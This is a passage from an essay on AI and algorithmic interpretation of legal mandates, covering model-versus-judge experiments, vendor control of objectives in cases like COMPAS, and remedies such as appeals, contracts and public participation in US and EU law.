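Kappa was 0.42, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 48% of cases. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the specification's wording. When a single judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. A regulator measuring how often a company's models break the company's own rules could therefore get estimates that differ fivefold, depending on how the regulator combined the judges' votes.

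These requests were deliberately difficult, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer careless mistakes, but greater skill won't let a judge determine which of two conflicting principles should take priority if the document doesn't specify it.

### Rules, standards and human judges

Human judges also disagree, so it makes sense to compare models with them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern.

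In a lecture on this research, Eric Posner contrasted formalist judges, who follow legal rules strictly, with realist ones, who also respond to considerations such as fairness and sympathy (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). GPT-4o and law students both behaved like formalists. Posner and Saran took this as a sign that the model was worse than the judges, since otherwise students would be better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because experience may teach judges when a precedent would lead to injustice, but it may also make them more confident in acting on their sympathies. An experiment that changes only how likeable a defendant seems can't distinguish wisdom from bias.

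Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested rules against standards directly. In its test case, a driver gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in an accident, and a court has to decide which state's law applies. Some versions gave the court a fixed rule for this and others a looser standard. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were. Lawtee reports in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges made errors under both the rule and the standard. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, as most lawyers would expect, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

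This is good evidence that a model can apply a standard consistently and ignore irrelevant facts. It doesn't show what a model does when a standard has no settled answer, because the researchers had to know what the standard required before they could mark GPT-5's results as correct. Their standard resembled the part of the bankruptcy law on which all courts agree, not "undue hardship". A test of open standards would need cases on which experienced judges still disagree after careful thought, and it would have no answer key. Researchers could still measure whether a model gave the same verdict when they reworded the facts, and whether it acknowledged that the other verdict was reasonable.

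### Mistake or open text?

Models can disagree about a mandate because some of them made a mistake or because the mandate is ambiguous, and counting how many models chose each reading doesn't show which. The bankruptcy programs that let fraudsters escape their debts were wrong, so they aren't evidence that the statute was ambiguous. But two programs that used different tests for undue hardship could both be following real courts.

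A few checks can help a developer find out why models disagree about a mandate. The first is to put the same question to one model several times, in slightly different words. If its verdict keeps changing, the variation reflects the model more than the text. If each model is steady but they differ from one another, the developer can give all of them the relevant precedents and definitions. A disagreement that then disappears was probably due to missing information. If it remains, the developer can tell them all to read narrowly, or all to read broadly, as He and colleagues did. If the models then agree, they had differed over how to read. If careful readers with the same information and method still disagree, the mandate's authors most likely left something undecided.

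Zhang and colleagues treat such splits as useful, since they show where a specification needs a clearer definition or another example. That is sensible advice for a company that can edit its own document, but an agency applying a statute can't always follow it, because adding a definition may settle a question the legislature deliberately left open. According to He and colleagues, ambiguity can be a legitimate trade-off, but its value depends on institutions that can catch a bad interpretation. A court that misreads "undue hardship" publishes its reasons, and a higher court can overrule it, but when a judge model misreads a principle during training, the result is a slightly different reward.

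Agreement can also mislead. All nine teams of computer scientists, who had similar training, treated "undue hardship" as though its meaning were obvious. Anyone who surveyed only them would have concluded that the phrase was unambiguous. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one on another's output, so five models that all lean towards broad readings may agree on a case that would divide five judges. A split among models is reasonable grounds for asking whether a mandate is open to more than one reading, but unanimity is much weaker evidence that its meaning is settled.

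### One reader for everybody

Suppose every bankruptcy court used the same model to decide student loan cases, and the model always applied the strict test for undue hardship. Debtors would gain more consistent treatment. Two people with the same income, debts and health can now get different results because they live in different parts of the country, and it is hard to explain to the one who loses why that is fair.

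Relying on one model would also change the risk. Imagine 100 courts facing a new question, each with a 20% chance of choosing the worse of two readings. If they decide independently, about 20 will get it wrong, and there is practically no chance that most of them will. If all 100 use one model with the same 20% chance of error, the expected number of mistakes is still 20, but there is a 20% chance that all 100 courts will get it wrong. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because no other court is deciding differently.

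If neither reading is better, uniformity still removes useful information. When some courts use the lenient test for undue hardship, other courts can see what happens when more people can cancel their loans, and the Supreme Court and Congress can see that there is a question to settle. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton highlights Posner and Saran's remark that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". They mean that judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome, and that judges differ in their philosophies. If a model always chose the strict test, lawyers arguing for the lenient one would have fewer conflicting decisions to cite.

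Tolerating this disagreement harms debtors in strict courts. The case for tolerating it is most convincing while a question is new and people are still learning the effects of each reading. After forty years, a split may persist only because nobody with the power to resolve it has made the effort.

Even using a single model would not guarantee a stable reading. Its developer might replace it with a version that leaned the other way, which would change how "undue hardship" was applied across the country without a new statute or court opinion. Changing suppliers could have the same effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude models consistently put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini models on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok on efficiency. If an agency told one of these models to treat claimants "fairly and promptly," its choice of supplier might determine how much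 weight promptness received.

Using several models would reveal such differences if the agency recorded where the models disagreed instead of only taking a majority vote. It could refer those cases to an official, much as the county could refer the choice between clinics A and B to its board. But it would also have to send the official a random sample of the cases where the models agreed, since they might all have missed the same ambiguity.

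## Who should choose the target, and how can it stay open to challenge?

An agency that chooses a language model may also be choosing how to weigh promptness against fairness, often without knowing it. People who favour formal objectives see this as a reason to write the objective down. A caseworker who thinks some claimants are more deserving may never say so, and nobody can inspect her thoughts afterwards. Before a program can do the same work, somebody has to state what it should maximize, and others can then read the statement and object.

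### The case for a written target

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that officials can declare a program's purpose before they use it and let others verify afterwards that the program kept to it. One part of this is what the paper calls "procedural regularity", which means applying the same announced rules in every case. An agency can demonstrate this without publishing the program. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from the program. Nobody can read the program from the string, but a changed program would no longer match it. The agency can later reveal the program to a court, which can check it against the string. The agency can also give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed program produced a particular result without revealing how the program works.

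Kroll and colleagues think that publishing a program's source code helps less than most people expect. Few citizens can read the code, experts struggle to predict from it how the program will behave, and tax cheats could use it to avoid an audit. They also accept that a program can apply a bad policy with perfect consistency.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, describe how a stated objective could limit an agency's discretion. Suppose officials at the federal workplace safety agency draft several versions of a new rule and write an objective function. A program then simulates how profit-seeking employers would respond to each version and selects the one with the highest score. The officials can still reject the result. Coglianese and Lehr compare the program to a thermometer that food inspectors use when they decide how cold to keep fish. The comparison fits the search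 for the best rule but not the choice of objective, because measuring temperature doesn't settle how much spoiled fish to tolerate.

Officials often have to state how much worse one kind of error is than another. Suppose an inspection agency treats missing a dangerous workplace as ten times as bad as making a needless inspection. It should then inspect any workplace with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being dangerous. If it treats a miss as only three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25%. Inspectors have always made this trade-off, but usually without stating a ratio that anyone could dispute.

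In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett expect lawmakers to enact complex goals that machines will translate into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". They claim that these commands, which they call micro-directives, provide the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. A driver in Fairport would get a speed limit specific to the street and the moment, much like the limits on the imagined electronic signs that change every minute.

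Micro-directives would remove the driver's uncertainty, but the machine could not choose a speed until somebody specified how many minutes of drivers' time are worth one injury. Ohio's legislators avoided that question by requiring a "reasonable" speed. Legislators would also struggle to supervise the directives, because nobody could read them all. A driver told to go no faster than 23 miles an hour could not tell whether that number followed from the goal.

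All these proposals include the claim that a written objective exposes value choices that officials now make silently. This is true when officials write the objective themselves and let others see it.

### When the vendor chooses

The basic terms of a program's objective function "will always remain disclosable" under US public records law, according to a 2017 Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs summary of Coglianese and Lehr's argument. Their article adds that a contractor may lawfully keep its mathematical methods secret. The public would then know why an agency chose a rule, but not fully how it computed the answer.

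A right to see a model's objective helps little if the agency never had a copy, and agencies often can't explain even what a model is for. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed records requests about six programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and details of its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to measure its success.

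Mulligan and Bamberger blame the way agencies buy software. US procurement law is designed to ensure a fair price and honest bidding, and it generally lets only losing bidders challenge a contract. The people the software will be used to judge usually have no say. Policy choices then come built into the product's settings. Amazon's face-recognition service, for example, had a default confidence threshold of 80%, although Amazon recommended 99% for many police uses. A police department that kept the default accepted far more false matches than it would have at the recommended threshold.

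The best-known legal challenge to such software came from Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. Its developer refused to explain how the program calculated its scores, calling the method a trade secret. Wisconsin said that the program compared each offender with a group of the same gender, but the courts could not establish how gender affected the result. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had considered this question when it bought the program.

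In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the score. Nishi, in *Privatizing Sentencing*, notes that it did so partly because the sentencing judge had known no more about the program than Loomis did. The two were equal only because neither could question the developer's choices. The court also required reports containing the score to include a warning to judges that its workings were secret and that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Nishi argues that judges who can't understand a score rely more on the private policy decisions behind it.

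Disclosure would also have revealed a problem with what these programs predict. Nobody can observe every crime, so designers predict new arrests instead of new offences. Police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so two people who behave identically can have different chances of arrest. Somebody has to decide whether arrests are a good enough proxy to use in sentencing, and Wisconsin had left that decision to a company.

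Despite this contrast, both camps want accountable officials to choose the objective. Kroll and colleagues warn lawmakers not to let programmers fill the gaps in a statute, because a programmer's choice affects everyone at once, voters can't hold the programmer responsible, and he or she probably knows little about the policy. Coglianese and Lehr warn that junior analysts may set a program's specifications without realizing how much depends on them. The records requests suggest that, in practice, officials often don't choose the objective.

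### Does optimization need agreement first?

Accountable officials may also be unable to agree on an objective. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, calls it circular to expect AI to produce solutions above politics, since people must settle the political question before they can tell the program what to optimize. Rehak thinks using AI to predict when a machine will break down needs little public debate, because hardly anyone disputes the goal or the method. Most people also want to improve children's learning, but they disagree about teaching methods and how much data to collect on pupils. If a program recommended a car-free city, residents would immediately argue about the priorities its designers had given it.

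In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine a country that agrees to reduce economic inequality and gives the task to an AI system. Policymakers choose a measure of inequality, decide which taxes and exemptions the system may change, and give it access to detailed financial data. The system then tries different taxes on different people, observes how they respond, and keeps adjusting. Mökander and Schroeder think such a system is possible but call the political agreement it depends on "highly unlikely".

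Even that agreement would not be enough to choose the formula. Suppose ten people share $1 million of income under one of two tax plans:

| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | Four people get $50,000, five get $100,000 and one gets $300,000 | Eight people get $55,000 and two get $280,000 |
| Gini index | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Palma ratio | 1.50 | 1.27 |

Lower numbers mean less inequality on both measures. The Gini index uses everyone's income and is lower under the first plan. The Palma ratio divides the income of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40%, leaving out everyone in between, and is lower under the second. A legislature could therefore vote unanimously to reduce inequality without knowing whether it had voted to cut the incomes of four people in the middle by $45,000 each.

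Mökander and Schroeder make three objections to the imaginary system. It pursues equality at the expense of other values, such as individual freedom. It treats taxpayers as means to an end, which undermines their sense of obligation to each other. And if it learns to influence people's attitudes, it may change what they later want from the tax system, and so help choose the goal it is supposed to serve.

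They still think formalizing can help democracies. Citizens may not understand how the system works, but they can debate whether taxes should equalize incomes or opportunities, and the system can't run until somebody has decided. This is a good argument for debating the goal but a weaker one for debating the details, because far more people have views about equality than about the Palma ratio. If a government published both formulas, most of the people affected would still need an expert to tell them what was at stake.

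### Remedies and their costs

Governments can keep a target open to challenge in several ways. Each helps with at least one of the three tests of faithfulness: verdicts, reasons and authority.

| Remedy | What it helps preserve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators vote on the weights | Authority | Slow to agree and slow to correct |
| The public deliberates or votes | Authority, if participants are representative | Time and money |
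| Several measures without a total | Reasons and authority | Less consistency between cases |
| The formula can only approve, or only advise | Verdicts in unusual cases, and authority | Staff time and some wrong approvals |
| Reasons in each case | Reasons | Speed |
| Appeal | Verdicts, for people who appeal | Delay and legal expense |
| Fixed dates for revision | Authority over time | Repeated studies and less certainty |
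| Contract terms for vendors | Authority, by giving officials information | A higher price or fewer bidders |

**Legislators' weights.** Congress has set an exact formula for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states pay for together. The basic federal share of a state's costs is

1 − 0.45 × (state's average income ÷ national average income)²

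with a minimum of 50% and a maximum of 83%. A state with the national average income gets 55%, and one with 80% of the average gets 71%. A state 20% above the average would get 35% without the minimum, so the minimum is worth a great deal to rich states. Members of Congress can be asked to defend every number. But Congress has kept the basic formula since 1965, although its own auditors have argued for decades that average income is a poor measure of what a state needs. Putting a weight into a statute gives elected people authority over it without ensuring that they will use it.

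**Public participation.** When US transplant officials surveyed volunteers about how to rank lung patients, they kept the final decision for themselves. A binding vote would give participants more power, but someone would still have to choose how to combine their answers. Suppose five county residents say that a person without a car should count 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 times as much as a person with one. Using the average answer, 3, would lead to clinic B, while using the median, or middle answer, 2, would lead to clinic A.

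If residents prefer weights closer to their own answer, a majority prefers the median, 2, to any other weight. The median is also harder to manipulate. The resident who said 6 could raise the average to 5 by saying 16, but the median would stay at 2. Both advantages weaken when residents must set several weights together, because majority preferences can then form a cycle like Condorcet's.

The county could publish several measures for each proposed clinic: how many residents it would serve, how many of them have no car, and how many can't reach any doctor now. The board would then choose a site and explain why. This keeps the argument in terms that residents understand. But two boards with the same figures could choose differently. Publishing past decisions beside each new one would make favouritism easier to spot.

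An agency can let a program approve claims but never refuse them. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims that take an hour each. If a program approves the 7,000 clearest ones, staff save 7,000 hours and can focus on people who might be refused. If 2% of those approvals are wrong and each mistake costs $500, the office loses $70,000. That may be a low price for the hours saved, and a person still considers every case before benefits are refused.

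Using the score only as advice is less reliable. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the health-risk score even though they could overrule it. Mulligan and Bamberger observe that some jurisdictions require judges to explain on the record any departure from a risk score. This makes following the score easier than departing from it, and a judge who releases somebody rated high-risk may be blamed if that person commits another crime. Houston's school district used a statistical score in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The teachers' union sued, and in a 2017 settlement the district agreed not to dismiss teachers primarily on the basis of the score. That wording leaves room for argument about how much the score can still count.

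In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops that served Muslim East African customers from accepting food stamps, after a computer system flagged their sales as likely fraud. The Department's letter gave reasons for suspicion, including large purchases minutes apart and totals in even dollars. Mulligan and Bamberger recount a journalist's explanation that women from these communities often shopped together, families might buy a whole goat to freeze, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound.

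The list of reasons let people see that the system had mistaken ordinary shopping for fraud, which a score of 87 out of 100 alone would not have shown. The list did not prevent the harm, because the Department gave its reasons with the decision instead of asking the shopkeepers about them first. Asking first would have taken longer, but the delay would have done little harm compared with a shop losing many of its customers.

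In 1970 the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be offered an in-person hearing before officials end their benefits. Six years later it allowed officials to stop disability benefits after reviewing only the paperwork. In the later case, it told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's costs. Coglianese and Lehr think automated decisions would often pass this test, though perhaps not for welfare. A cheap and accurate program does well on the test even if people get no chance to argue their case to a person.

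Appeals also correct decisions only for the people who bring them. If an agency refuses requests from 1,000 people, 1% of them appeal, and 75% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects seven or eight decisions. Those successes may reveal nothing about the formula, because a tribunal decides whether one person got the right answer. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts review agencies too sporadically, and focus too much on individual errors, to catch systemic faults. An agency could find more of these faults by having staff redo a random sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed.

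Kroll and colleagues worry that software locks in one reading of the law for as long as an agency uses it. They suggest sunset dates, after which the agency must review the software before continuing to use it, but concede that this may not lead to much change because people get used to what they have. The lung committee did correct its points for blood type within seven months, but a monitoring program and a count of deaths prompted it. An agency that reached a sunset date without new evidence would probably renew the software.

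The timing of a correction can also matter legally. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city but did not object to designing a fair test beforehand. Kroll and colleagues infer that agencies should look for discrimination while designing a program, because adjusting its results by race afterwards may be unlawful. A scheduled revision should therefore normally change the formula for future applicants and leave past rankings alone.

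**Contracts.** Few agencies can build their own software, so Coglianese and Lampmann's *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021) proposes writing safeguards into the contracts for buying it. A contract can require the vendor to disclose the basics of the program's design, test the program for accuracy and bias, and allow audits. The public can comment on the terms before the agency signs. Procurement officers can start without waiting for a new statute, and they have leverage because the federal government alone spends roughly $500 billion a year on contracts. This would help most with the failure in Wisconsin, where the state didn't know what it had bought. But an official has to know what to ask for, and a defendant may have no right to enforce a contract between the state and a company. Nishi therefore wants legislatures to strengthen the statutes on risk scores so that judges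 can understand and question the scores.

### What the law requires now

In an April 2025 memorandum, the US Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a year to adopt safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must document each system's intended purpose and expected benefit, test the system, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing for a particular use. The memorandum doesn't give the public a vote on what a system's purpose should be.

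European law gives individuals stronger rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers public bodies as well as companies, people generally have a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine, though national laws can permit exceptions with safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so having a person sign off on the decision doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had affected the result, and that a complex formula would not be one, so publishing the weights doesn't satisfy the duty to explain.

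In Medicare's 2026 trial of AI review, the clinician who must confirm each refusal works for a company that profits from refusals. The rule ensures that a qualified person looks at the case, but not that the person has enough time or can disagree without costing the company money. Haim argues that keeping a human "in the loop" isn't enough by itself, so agencies must plan how people and programs will work together. For Medicare, that could mean paying the company the same fee for an approval as for a refusal.

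US law is less clear about whether the public must have a say before an agency adopts an algorithm. Agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments if the rule will bind people, but they can issue guidance to their own staff without doing so. Haim considers an unemployment office that uses a program to determine who is eligible. The program looks like a binding rule if staff must follow it, but the office may call it an internal tool. The Internal Revenue Service has similarly called its own predictive models "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback.

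Requiring public comment on every update would be unworkable for a program that learns from new cases each week. An agency could instead invite comments on the objective, its weights and the constraints, and retrain the program as long as those stayed the same. Engineers could then correct bad predictions without a new round of comments, but would need one before changing what counts as a good result.
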